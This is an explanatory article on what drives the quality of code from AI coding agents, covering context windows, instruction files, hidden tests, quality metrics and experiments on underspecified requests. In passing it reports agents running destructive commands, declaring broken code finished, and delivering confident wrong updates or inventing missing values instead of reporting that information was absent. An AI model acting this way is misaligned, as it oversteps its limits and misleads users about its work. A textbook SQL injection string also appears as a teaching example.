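# Do Instructions and Existing Code Determine the Quality of Code Written by AI Agents?

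## What a coding agent reads and how its code is judged

A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, including source code, and such models now write a large share of new software. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. The code that agents write is sometimes wrong, insecure or hard to maintain, and people disagree about why. Some blame the agent's instructions, while others blame the existing code, the model or the difficulty of the task. To weigh these explanations, a reader needs to know what text reaches the model and what researchers measure when they call code good or bad.

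### From request to finished change

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex CLI. The software around the model, known as the harness, puts together a text and sends it to the model. The text is converted into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model produces new tokens one after another, and these are converted back into text. The result is either a message to the user, which ends the work, or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

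The context is all the text the model has available when it writes. A file that the agent never opens is not in the context, so it usually has no effect on what the model writes. The context has a maximum size. When a long session nears this limit, the harness replaces earlier text with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

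Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows one simulated task in Claude Code, with illustrative token counts. Before the user types anything, Claude Code loads about 7,850 tokens. The system prompt, which contains Anthropic's instructions on behaviour and tool use, takes up 4,200 of them. Two instruction files, one with the user's personal preferences and one for the project, take up 2,120. The rest covers the machine, the available tools and notes from earlier sessions. The user's request, "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh", adds 45 tokens (401 is the code a web server returns when it does not accept a user's credentials).

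The agent then opens the main authentication file, follows its imports to a second file, reads a third, looks at the existing tests and searches the project for the name `refreshToken`. It explains the bug (the program cancels the old token too early), edits the file, adds a test for the fix, runs the test suite and reports that everything passes. By then the context holds roughly 19,700 tokens, including about 7,500 tokens of code and search results that the agent fetched. The user's sentence makes up less than 0.25% of the context.

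### Three inputs, two routes

A user can choose the model and the harness but can't control how they work. The user can directly change the request, the instruction file and the surrounding code.

The request describes one piece of work. The instruction file is kept in the project, and the harness loads it at the start of every session. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md and Codex CLI for one named AGENTS.md, which Claude Code can also read in place of its own. Anthropic recommends using the file for build commands, conventions and the project's layout, and keeping it under 200 lines because agents follow longer files less reliably. The surrounding code is the code already in the repository (the project's folder of files and their history) when the agent starts. The user has less control over this code, because other people or earlier agents may have written most of it, and cleaning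 it up before handing over a task takes time.

The model receives both the request and the instruction file as instructions. Each message in the context has a role, and Codex CLI ranks the roles, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that Codex CLI and Claude Code both put the instruction file in a user message before the request. Claude Code also adds a preamble saying that these instructions override default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly.

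Code enters the context only as tool output, when the agent opens or searches a file. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority by default, so the model should treat a command inside it as information. This is because an attacker can plant commands in a web page or a downloaded file. But the *Model Spec* makes an allowance for programming, where a user who asks for a feature implicitly wants the coding assistant to act in line with AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. Existing code therefore still guides the agent, but when it contradicts an instruction, the agent's training to put instructions above tool output can settle the conflict.

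### Four kinds of quality

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve code written by language models. The review takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine characteristics, and uses four of them: correctness (the code does what it should), maintainability (people can understand it and change it), security (attackers cannot misuse it) and efficiency (it does not waste time or memory). Kadam never merges the four into one score, for a reason that a small invented function makes plain. It adds up a customer's orders and applies sales tax:

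```python
def order_total(db, customer, country):
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT price FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'"
    ).fetchall()
    if country == "DE":
        return round(sum(r[0] for r in rows) * 1.19, 2)
    if country == "FR":
        return round(sum(r[0] for r in rows) * 1.20, 2)
    return round(sum(r[0] for r in rows), 2)
```

Suppose the tests create a customer named Ada with one order of 100 and check that the function returns 119 for Germany, 120 for France and 100 elsewhere. The function passes all three tests, but it pastes the customer's name straight into a database query. Anyone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the query match every row and gets the total of all customers' orders. The code is also awkward to change. The tax rates sit inside a function about orders, so the next programmer who needs them for refunds will probably miss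 them and write them out again. A new rounding rule would require three edits. The function also fetches every order into Python to add them up, which would be noticeably slow with a million orders, when the database could do the sum itself.

Researchers usually measure correctness by running hidden tests, which the agent can never access, on its finished work. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes these tests from real repairs to open-source projects. The agent receives the project as it stood before the repair, along with the report of the problem. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), the harness adds the grading tests only after the agent has stopped and any changes it made to the files they affect have been discarded.

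Keeping the tests hidden matters because an agent's own passing tests are weak evidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs in which the model Qwen3.6-27B passed a test it had chosen itself. In about half of these runs, the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, and 28% of those patches (sets of edits) still failed the hidden tests.

Hidden tests can also be wrong, either too weak or too strict. The tests for `order_total` are too weak because none covers a customer called O'Brien, whose name would break the query. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites researchers who strengthened the SWE-bench tests and found 345 patches that the original tests had wrongly accepted. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems in a screened version of the benchmark, chosen because models often failed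 them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the tests are too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change, without considering other valid ways to do the job.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after comments.

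Most researchers measure maintainability with a static analyser, such as SonarQube, which reports likely faults and poor style in code without running it. Some analysers also compute complexity scores, such as the number of separate paths through a function. These tools take few resources to run and give the same result every time, but it is less clear that they capture what makes code hard to work with. `order_total`, for example, has only three paths and would score well. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity scores carried little information once the researchers had allowed for the functions' size. Using another language model as judge does not obviously help. On one benchmark, such judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

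Analysers with security rules look for known patterns of weakness, and their results differ. On the same generated code, Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of programs, while CodeQL flagged between 9.1% and 17%. In a different set, CodeQL caught 27 of 120 Java vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand. Studies can instead attack the finished program with real exploits, such as the odd customer name used against `order_total`. A successful exploit proves that the program has a hole, but a failed one rules out only that attack. A program that does nothing also resists every attack, so careful studies report a correct-and-secure rate, the share of attempts that both work and resist the exploits tried on them. In BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

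One can measure efficiency by timing a program against a reference solution, but a small speed-up in a single timing means very little. Kadam reports that the time for the same program varied by 12% from run to run, against 0.03% for a count of the processor instructions it executed. The size of the input matters too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 speed improvements that agents had written and projects had accepted. Of these, 18 delivered a real gain on the main workload, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Tests accompanied 28 of the fixes, but for 17 of those, the tests also pass on the old, slow code.

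A result about one of the four kinds of quality is therefore weak evidence about the others, which few researchers check. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 70 measured a kind of quality other than correctness and the one they aimed to improve.

### What "determines" can mean

Someone who says that the request determines the quality of the code may mean that a different request would have produced different code. To test this causal claim, a researcher gives an agent the same tasks under two conditions that differ in a single input and compares the results. The researcher repeats the runs because a model picks its tokens partly at random and can write different code from identical context. Xu and Wu tested the effect of adding one sentence to the user's instruction file. They measured how often the agents' choices matched the existing code's conventions, which is largely a matter of maintainability.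 The sentence raised the share of matching choices from 4.2% to 91.4%, an effect of 87.2 percentage points.

The speaker may instead mean that differences between requests account for most of the differences between good and bad results. R² measures this. It is the fraction of the variance in results (their average squared distance from the mean) that one can predict from the input, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For a straight line fitted through two quantities, R² is the square of their correlation. Kadam cites a study of C# tasks in which correctness and structural quality had a correlation of 0.075. That gives an R² of 0.0056, so structural quality would account for about half of one percent of the variation in correctness.

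An input can have a solid causal effect and still account for only a tiny share of the variance. In this invented example, an agent attempts four tasks, each many times from a short request and many times from a detailed one. The figures are the percentages of attempts that pass hidden tests.

| Task | Short request | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a scheduler | 5 | 15 |
| Fix a race between two processes | 30 | 40 |
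| Add a search filter | 60 | 70 |
| Correct a date format | 85 | 95 |

The detailed request adds 10 points on every task. The mean of all eight figures is 50, and their squared distances from it sum to 7,500. Predicting each figure from the request alone gives 45 or 55. Each prediction is 5 away from the mean, so the eight squared distances sum to 8 × 5² = 200. The request's R² is therefore 200 divided by 7,500, or 2.7%. The task accounts for the other 97.3% of the variation.

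Both numbers are right, but they are useful to different people. A programmer who needs the scheduler rewritten can't choose to work on a date format instead, but can write a better request, so the 10-point difference matters to them. A manager deciding which jobs to give to agents would learn more from comparing the tasks.

The share of variance explained also depends on which cases a researcher includes. If all four tasks had been equally hard, with a 45% pass rate from the short request and 55% from the detailed one, the request would have explained all the variation, but its effect would still have been 10 points. A high R² in data from ordinary projects, where nobody assigned the inputs, need not reflect a cause. Teams that write thorough instruction files may also keep tidier code and choose better models, in which case the file will appear to explain successes it did not cause.

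## Three views of why agents write poor code

Most people who argue about bad agent code are not measuring effects or variance. They are arguing about blame, meaning who should have done something differently. Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that returns a customer's order total, with sales tax for Germany and France, and the agent writes `order_total` as it appears above, with the customer's name pasted into the database query. The user said nothing about attackers. The rest of the project may well paste names into its queries too. Yet the safe version takes a single line, and current models have no trouble writing it:

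```python
db.execute("SELECT price FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (customer,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the name, which the program sends to the database separately, so the database never executes it as part of a command. The fault lies with the user, the existing code or the model, depending on which of these facts seems most important.

### Blaming the request

In *You get what you prompt* (2026), Ross Palmer imagines two people building software with Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude warns each of them that the database is insecure and asks whether to proceed. One says to keep adding features, and the other fixes the security problems first. Palmer asks whether the two apps will be equally secure, and suggests that code is often bad or bloated because nobody took the time to prompt for anything better. Debugging and closing security gaps are chores even for someone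 who never writes code, and Palmer calls skipping them "operator ignorance".

This is the easiest case for blaming the user, because Claude has already pointed out the problem. The user who asked for `order_total` got no warning, so the argument for blaming that user has to be about missing information. Tweag's *Prompt Engineering*, part of the software consultancy's handbook on coding agents, argues that the model can't guess what the user is thinking and so depends entirely on what the user says. It blames vague prompts for wasted time and for hallucinations, which are facts or functions that the model makes up, and advises treating each prompt like a task for a junior developer.

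The companies that make the agents give similar advice. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude can infer intent but can't read minds, and more precise instructions mean fewer corrections later. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to Codex, recommends that a request state a goal, the relevant context, the constraints and the conditions for considering the work finished. For `order_total`, the goal would be to calculate the total with tax, and the context would name the file where the project keeps its tax rates. The constraints could include sending user input to the database separately from the query text. The work would be finished when the tests pass, including one for a customer called O'Brien.

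In *The Prompt is the Product*, Schalk Neethling ranks the quality and structure of the instructions above the choice of model or tools. Neethling's example is a request of several hundred words for a website feature that lets editors choose which sections of a form to show. The request names an existing form, explains why the team builds forms from reusable sections, and describes what editors should be able to do without dictating how. It asks for a test of every variation and for new tests wherever the existing code lacks them, and ends by asking for a plan and no code. Neethling wants this much detail because agents start each session with no memory of the project, and without a real file to inspect they may invent patterns that clash with the rest of the code. Much of the request therefore points the agent to existing code, so it works only if that code is worth imitating.

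The OpenAI and Anthropic guides are less strict. OpenAI tells users that Codex often gives a strong result from an imperfect prompt, and that clear prompting mainly makes results more reliable in large codebases or when the stakes are high. Anthropic considers vague prompts useful for exploration. Its guide puts more weight on giving Claude a check it can run, such as a test suite, because Claude stops when the work looks done, and without a check the user has to catch every mistake. Both companies sell these agents, so they have a reason to prefer explanations that don't blame the product. But a user guide can only recommend things that users can change, so the absence of the model's own faults from these guides is weak evidence about where most faults come from.

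Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, turns the same idea into a research hypothesis. Security tests for coding agents usually give the agent a task with no security requirements, attack the result and report a low score, which readers take to mean that the model writes insecure code. Farinha says that such a score mixes two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the model could not write the secure version. In a specification failure, it could have, but did not because the requirement was unstated. If stating the requirements improves the code with the same model, at least some of the failures were specification failures.

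Farinha also answers the objection that security should go without saying. Organisations that follow established security practice don't leave each programmer to decide what an application needs. They first classify the application by how exposed it is, how sensitive its data are and how much damage a breach would do, and this determines which requirements apply. Without that classification, a programmer has to guess, just as an agent does. Farinha has an interest here, since he works for a security firm and wrote the open-source manual that supplies the requirements for his experiments.

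### The "skill issue" argument

Developers have borrowed the phrase "skill issue" from video game players, who say it to someone who blames the game for losing. Developers use it to mean that the user is responsible for the whole setup around the model as well as for the request. *Skill Issue* (Kyle, 2026) presents this view from HumanLayer, a company that builds tools for coding agents. After dozens of projects and hundreds of sessions, the company kept concluding that "it's not a model problem. It's a configuration problem." Kyle argues against waiting for a better model because users will give a smarter model bigger and harder problems, and it will fail at those in new ways.

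Addy Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) gives examples of failures that engineers blame on the model but could prevent themselves. If the agent doesn't know a convention, the engineer adds it to AGENTS.md. If it runs a destructive command, the engineer adds a hook, a script that the harness runs automatically and can use to block such commands. If it keeps declaring broken code finished, the engineer makes the harness run a type check and send the errors back to the agent. Osmani wants every line of an AGENTS.md file to trace back to something that went wrong or to a hard outside constraint. Birgitta Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* similarly describes the human's job as improving the controls that should have prevented an issue when it keeps recurring.

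Osmani also quotes Anthropic's remark that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own. This is in tension with Kyle's slogan. A hook that blocks destructive commands exists because the model sometimes runs them, and the user's ability to fix that problem doesn't mean the user caused it.

*Why people suck at using LLMs* argues that many developers use coding agents badly. A common retort is "so I'm holding it wrong?", which refers to Apple blaming users' grip when one of its phones lost signal, though they were holding it in the ordinary way. The essay replies that they are holding it wrong, because a phone is for everybody, while a coding agent is a professional tool that takes learning, like the text editor Vim. It says many developers can't describe what they want at the right level of detail, refuse to plan, or expect an operating system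 from a four-word prompt. Avdi Grimm's *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?* supports part of this argument. Grimm finds agents transformative for writing code, but has watched junior developers accept the agents' suggestions without thinking and produce buggy code that is hard to change.

Ben Sinclair took the opposite view in a blunt comment on *Why Developers Blame AI for Their Own Thinking Gaps* (Parashar, 2026). He wrote that even the clearest prompt can produce calls to library functions that don't exist, a fault that Tweag attributes to vague prompts.

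James Bennett's *Let's talk about LLMs* finds a contradiction in how advocates defend the tools. They say that good results take practice and a solid grounding in software design, but also that agents will let people without training make their own software. Untrained users don't know how to write a specification or an instruction file, and may get a program that seems to work but shows its faults much later. *Why people suck at using LLMs* avoids this objection by treating agents as tools for professionals, but its defence then offers nothing to other users.

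Bennett adds that skilled teams get poor results too. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that promotes coding with agents, had agents write and review a rebuild of Next.js, a widely used website framework. The first release couldn't run the default Next.js application, and a published disclosure described security problems. The team had decided which features the rebuild had and copied over the tests for those, which left out tests of rarer cases where the software has to fail safely. Someone who blames the user can fairly reply that this was a mistake in setting up the work. But if such a well-placed team gets the setup wrong, most users will too, and telling them to use the tool properly won't improve much code.

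### Blaming the existing code

Existing code can influence what an agent writes because it usually fills far more of the context than the request does. A model that has learned to write likely continuations will tend to write similar code.

In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) of OpenAI describes how a small team there built a product of about a million lines in five months, with Codex writing all the code. Codex reproduced patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and the code drifted. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until there was too much to clean. They then wrote their rules into the repository, enforced them with automatic checks, and set background agents to look for violations and propose repairs. The checks also enforce strict layers that limit which parts of the program can depend on others. Teams usually put off that kind of architecture until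 they have hundreds of engineers, but Lopopolo calls it an early prerequisite when agents write the code.

However, the repository started empty, and no human wrote any of its code. Apart from those in a few templates, any poor patterns Codex later copied were its own. Lopopolo's account is good evidence that agents copy flaws from existing code, but those flaws would still have originated with the model or the people prompting it.

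In *AI-Ready Code*, written for CodeScene, Tornhill (2026) argues more generally that poor code confuses agents as much as it gives them bad patterns to copy. Deeply nested loops and functions with too many paths confuse a model for much the same reasons they confuse a person, so agents break things more often in such code. Tornhill also argues that careless use of agents multiplies technical debt, the extra work that accumulates from poor code, because it adds defects and complexity without any lasting gain in speed. He calls healthy code a prerequisite for safe use of AI and expects failures to rise steeply in the worst files. He bases this expectation on patterns in human work, because the study behind the paper covered only files that scored 7 or higher on Code Health, CodeScene's maintainability scale from 1 to 10.

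CodeScene supplies both the score and much of the evidence. It also sells tools that compute the score and feed it to agents, and the paper ends by recommending them. Ian Thomas's *Your AI Agent Has a Code Quality Problem* reaches the same view after work on a very large, old codebase at Meta, though it leans on research by CodeScene's Markus Borg, Tornhill and two co-authors. Thomas writes that AI gives teams with neglected code "a new, faster way to accumulate" technical debt, and that the resulting bugs appear in the code that is hardest to debug. Thomas recommends sorting a codebase into zones and having people lead the work on the worst files until those files improve.

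Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from the company's DORA research programme, applies similar reasoning to whole organisations. It calls AI an amplifier of the strengths of strong organisations and the dysfunctions of weak ones, and it finds that the greatest returns come from good internal platforms, clear workflows and well-aligned teams. Bennett objects that the report recommends practices any competent team should follow anyway, and that its evidence on code quality appears to come from respondents' own impressions. *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), from the engineering analytics vendor Faros, reports falling quality in the organisations it studied and presents this as a direct counterpoint to DORA's conclusion that strong foundations protect a team.

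Some of the copying may also come from instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar, describes a new line in Claude Code's system prompt that calls for "code that reads like the surrounding code", with the same naming, idiom and density of comments. This helps maintainability in a tidy project. But if the existing code pastes names into queries, an agent could apply the line too broadly and do the same. It would then be unclear whether the existing code, the instruction or the model's reading of it caused the problem.

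### Blaming the model and the task

People who blame the model hold it to the standard of a competent programmer, who would send the name separately when asked for `order_total`, without needing a reminder. Such a reminder would teach the model nothing new, so if the reminder removes the flaw, the model could have written the safe version all along.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is built around this standard. Its specifications describe what the software should do but don't mention security, because that is how people ask for software. The agent still has to decide how to handle untrusted input, protect sensitive data and limit access, and users who only check that the program works never look at those decisions. For example, a document importer can open ordinary archives correctly and still let a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder.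 Users don't want this, even if they didn't think to mention it. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which was tested, so the people holding models responsible here include some who make them.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) extends the argument to flaws that agents copy from existing code. Agents often identify these flaws when they review their own work, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The paper treats the gap between what a model can recognise and what it writes as an alignment problem, a failure to make the model act on its knowledge when the existing code contains the flaw. On this view, existing code still matters, but a good agent should know when to depart from it.

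Blaming the user also assumes that the user could have done better. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines software whose owners leave the implementation to an agent, and points out that people without security expertise can neither choose a secure design nor spot a flaw in the code. It recommends that the harness enforce recurring requirements at every stage, such as checking on the server that a user has permission to do something. It also recommends that an unresolved risk stop the work, whereas Palmer thinks a warning is enough. Expertise may not help much. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that engineers who can explain security concerns when asked still leave them out of their first prompts, partly because the tools present coding as a matter of function alone. It recommends that assistants raise the subject themselves and, for sensitive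 code, make engineers confirm the security requirements before any code is written.

Shihipar reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. One deleted rule was to write no comments by default, which older models needed because their comments were often wrong. If a newer model doesn't need an instruction that an older one did, the instruction was making up for a weakness in the older model.

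The difficulty of the task belongs here too, since rewording the instructions doesn't make a hard problem easy. In *Does Working with Bad Code Make Agents Worse?*, Gilboy concludes that good code helps agents but that the agent and the task are much bigger factors. Gilboy works for Sourcery, which sells automated code review, and there is a market for that whichever explanation is right.

The comparison with a competent programmer is convincing for the pasted name, which no user could want, but weak for access rules that only the user knows. Whether one customer may see another's order total is a policy that nobody could infer, and a company whose purchasing manager checks everyone's orders may allow it. An employee also remembers last month's security incident and can ask a colleague, while an agent has only its context.

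### What each view predicts

An experiment that adds a security reminder can't settle who is to blame for insecure code, because both sides expect the reminder to work. Farinha would say it fixed an inadequate specification, while someone who blames the model would say it proved the model could have written secure code all along. They disagree about what a request should imply by default. Experiments can provide only indirect evidence on that question, by showing how many flaws remain after the reminder and whether newer models still need it.

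Other claims conflict less than they seem to. Neethling describes what one programmer can change on one job, while Gilboy describes what separates jobs that succeed from jobs that fail. Both could be right, as in the invented example of the short and detailed requests.

The three explanations do lead to different forecasts. If the request is the main cause, then a fuller request should improve the code a great deal with the same model in the same project, and different models should produce similar work once they all have the full request. If the existing code is the main cause, the same request should give worse results in a messier copy of the project, and good instructions should repair only part of the damage. If the model is the main cause, large differences between models should remain when the request and the code are identical, and flaws should appear even in clean or empty projects.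 Experiments can test these forecasts on nine points:

1. **Missing information.** When a request omits something the solution depends on, people who blame the user expect a wrong guess. People who blame the model think a good agent would search the code or ask.
2. **Wording.** Palmer's argument implies that asking for better code produces it. If a general plea for quality changes nothing, only specific information counts.
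3. **Security reminders.** Farinha expects a large gain from stating the requirements, and whatever flaws remain would be harder to pin on the user.
4. **Instruction files.** Kyle and Osmani expect a short file to prevent repeated mistakes, while Shihipar's account suggests that newer models need fewer rules.
5. **Copied flaws.** Lopopolo expects agents to reproduce poor patterns. The open question is whether they also copy flaws that they can recognise as dangerous.
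6. **Conflicts.** If an instruction asks for one thing and the existing code does another, the agent's choice shows which has the stronger hold.
7. **Messy code.** Tornhill expects more broken changes. Agents might instead reach the same result after more reading and at a higher cost.
8. **Accumulation.** Lopopolo and Thomas expect small flaws to compound as agents build on earlier agents' work, which a test of a single change would miss.
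9. **Shares.** Gilboy expects the agent and the task to outweigh the quality of the code, and Neethling expects the instructions to outweigh the model.

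## What happens when the request leaves out needed information

An underspecified request leaves out, or states ambiguously, something the correct solution depends on. An agent can find the missing information by searching the code if it is in a file the agent hasn't opened, but has to ask if only the user knows it.

### Counting the missing facts

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, give a way to count what is missing. Each edit needs certain facts, such as the name of a function or the value a test expects. A fact can be in the context, because the agent read it or the harness supplied it, or the model can have memorised it in training. The number of needed facts that come from neither source is the edit's "coherence debt":

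```
D = | C ∖ (R ∪ K) |
```

C is the set of facts the edit needs, R is the set of facts in the context when the agent writes, and K is the set of facts the model remembers. |C ∖ (R ∪ K)| is the number of needed facts that are in neither R nor K.

In this invented example, a user asks for a function `refund_total` to go with `order_total`, and the agent has read only the file that contains `order_total`. A correct `refund_total` depends on six facts.

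| Fact | In the context | In the model's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are in the `price` column of `orders` | yes | no |
| Germany's tax rate is 19% | yes | yes |
| France's tax rate is 20% | yes | yes |
| A question mark is the placeholder in a query | no | yes |
| Returned orders have status code 7 | no | no |
| The company keeps 5 euros of every refund | no | no |

The context and memory each cover three facts, but two facts are in both, so together they cover four of the six and D = 6 − 4 = 2. The agent can reduce D to 1 by opening the file that defines the status codes. It can't reduce D to 0 by reading, because nobody wrote down the 5-euro fee. The user has to mention the fee, or the agent has to ask about it.

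To test the account, Mohammadi and colleagues invented four programming libraries, so no model could have memorised their rules, and asked models to update code from version 1 of each library to version 2. Each update had 12 requirements. When the models had only a description of the task, with no files or tools, none of the 154 attempts met a single requirement. The researchers then added the change log and source files to the prompt. Of 300 attempts, 299 met at least 9 requirements and 213 met all 12. The researchers treat this second result as calibration, because models should follow rules they are given. The first result is more informative because it means the models could not guess even one rule. The researchers checked for specific changes in the text of each file, which is a narrow measure of correctness.

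Models can fill in missing information from memory when the library is well known. Pydantic is a popular Python library for checking data. When models worked from memory alone to update code that uses it, 32 of 36 attempts passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed everything in the library, 66 of 70 attempts, from seven families of models, passed the same 24 tests. Models from different companies had the same gaps in their memory and failed the same tests.

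The formula also implies that a missing fact should affect only the work that depends on it. Another experiment used eight groups of three files. The files in each group shared a random value, and four hidden tests covered each group. The researchers removed some of the values and ran the agents.

| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median), out of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

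Four Claude models and Codex all lost the same share of tests, to within three percentage points. Their token use differed by a factor of 12.5 when every value was present, but those that used more tokens recovered no more when values were missing. The results follow a straight line partly because the experiment used eight groups that did not depend on one another. In an ordinary project, a wrong guess about a shared data format could break everything that uses it.

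### Guessing or stopping

Mohammadi and colleagues removed all eight values and counted how often each agent stopped and said that information was missing.

| Model and harness | Attempts in which the agent reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
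| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

That makes 17 of 46 attempts. The two agents at the bottom of the table delivered a confident wrong update in every attempt. Haiku created the missing files with made-up values in three of its eight attempts. Eight attempts per model is a small sample, but a separate run of 96 with Haiku gave almost the same rate, 13.5%.

No agent could have passed the tests, so the difference between them is what they told the user. Users can supply a missing file if the agent reports it, but they may not notice a plausible wrong value until much later. The four Claude models worked from the same request in the same harness, so this difference comes from the model. One model asked every time, which supports the view that a good agent would ask.

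Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, found a similar split on real software problems. When they removed information from bug reports, a Qwen model searched more widely and sometimes ran out of turns, while a Gemma model settled early on a plausible interpretation and based its fix on that.

### From invented tasks to real repositories

Mohammadi and colleagues could count missing facts because they had planted them. Their substitute for real repositories was the share of files, among those linked to an edited file by imports, that the agent had read shortly before the edit. They applied this measure to agents' attempts at 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Successful attempts scored no higher than failed ones, although they should have if reading the right files leads to success. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores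 higher than a randomly chosen failure, was about 0.49, where 0.5 is a coin toss.

The researchers offer two explanations. Models may remember popular open-source projects from training and so not need to read them. Imports may also be a poor guide to what an edit depends on, since they identified only 40% of the true dependencies in the invented tasks, where those were known. Either explanation is consistent with the basic account, but it also means that nobody can yet calculate D for an ordinary task and predict whether the agent will fail. Most of the experiments were library updates, and the researchers expect the account to explain less about edits to a single file. The count also ignores contradictions between facts, such as a written standard that conflicts with the code.

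Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) provide more direct evidence that omissions matter in real projects. They had GPT-5 rewrite bug reports and other issues from SWE-bench Verified so that each lacked one to three kinds of information. An agent using the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 43.8% of 700 sampled problems when given the full text and 23.7% when given the shortened text.

They then estimated which kinds of information mattered most using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The Shapley value of a kind of information is the average improvement from adding it, taken over every order in which the different kinds could be added. Suppose an agent solves 20% of problems with neither the error message nor guidance on the fix, 40% with only the error message, 30% with only the guidance and 44% with both. The error message adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 14 if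 it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17. The guidance adds 10 or 4, so its value is 7. The two values sum to the whole gain of 24 points.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied the method to a statistical model that predicted success from the kinds of information in each issue. Error information, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash), had the highest average value at 0.183. Implementation details came next at 0.098, and a description of the expected behaviour had 0.057. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the order is only suggestive. The researchers conclude that the information people most often leave out is not the information that matters most, but their figures conflict. In their discussion, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the underspecified issues they examined and error information from 33%, while their breakdown by category reverses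 these percentages. If the breakdown is right, the information people most often leave out is also the information with the highest average value.

In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) took 65 bug reports that contained every kind of information they were studying, removed one kind or a combination at a time, and ran three models on each version. Removing the reproduction steps (instructions for making the bug appear) and the expected behaviour together had no significant effect, although human developers value both. Removing suggested fixes multiplied the odds of success by 0.65, which would lower a 50% chance of solving a problem to about 39%. Removing both suggested fixes and clues to the bug's location multiplied the odds by 0.42, which would lower the same chance to about 30%.

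Khatib and colleagues partly disagree. In their experiments on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, both models depended on location clues and on expected behaviour. Changes to the layout, such as removing section headings, could also lower success even when no content was lost. The disagreement over expected behaviour may come from the problems or from the models, and neither study can show which. In both studies, agents benefited from information that narrowed the search.

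That advice is awkward for the person writing the request, because someone who can say where the bug is and how to fix it has already done much of the work of fixing it. Of the 441 bug reports that Bruno and colleagues collected, 19% suggested a fix in words and 9% in code.

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gives agents interactive software that contains bugs. Five agents passed between 35.0% and 51.5% of the tasks when they had to find the bug themselves, and between 96.0% and 96.5% when the prompt described the bug and the correct behaviour. The gap between the best and worst agent shrank from 16.5 points to 0.5. This fits the view that the request is to blame for poor results, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for agents to differ. The typical change written by GPT-5.6 Luna also shrank from 49 lines to 13, so there was less new code to review and maintain.

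Agents could find some of this information themselves. *CodeScout* (Suri, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that does the searching before the agent starts. The program maps the repository's classes and functions, and a model chooses up to 15 places to look and analyses each one. The program then rewrites the request to include reproduction steps, expected behaviour and hints about where to make the fix. In one case, an agent failed after 21 steps with the original request but solved the problem in 6 steps with the rewritten one.

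The gains were modest. Of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the SWE-agent harness solved 125 instead of 114 with DeepSeek R1, 209 instead of 194 with GPT-5-mini, and 207 instead of 183 with Qwen3 Coder. These are relative gains of 7.7% to 13.1%, smaller than the 20% in the paper's abstract. The program used only the original request and the repository, so everything it added was already available to the agent. Yet when the researchers told agents to enrich the request themselves during the task, all three models solved fewer problems than without that instruction. This supports the "skill issue" view that the setup around the model matters, but not the idea that the user should have written a longer request.

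### Missing goals and missing constraints

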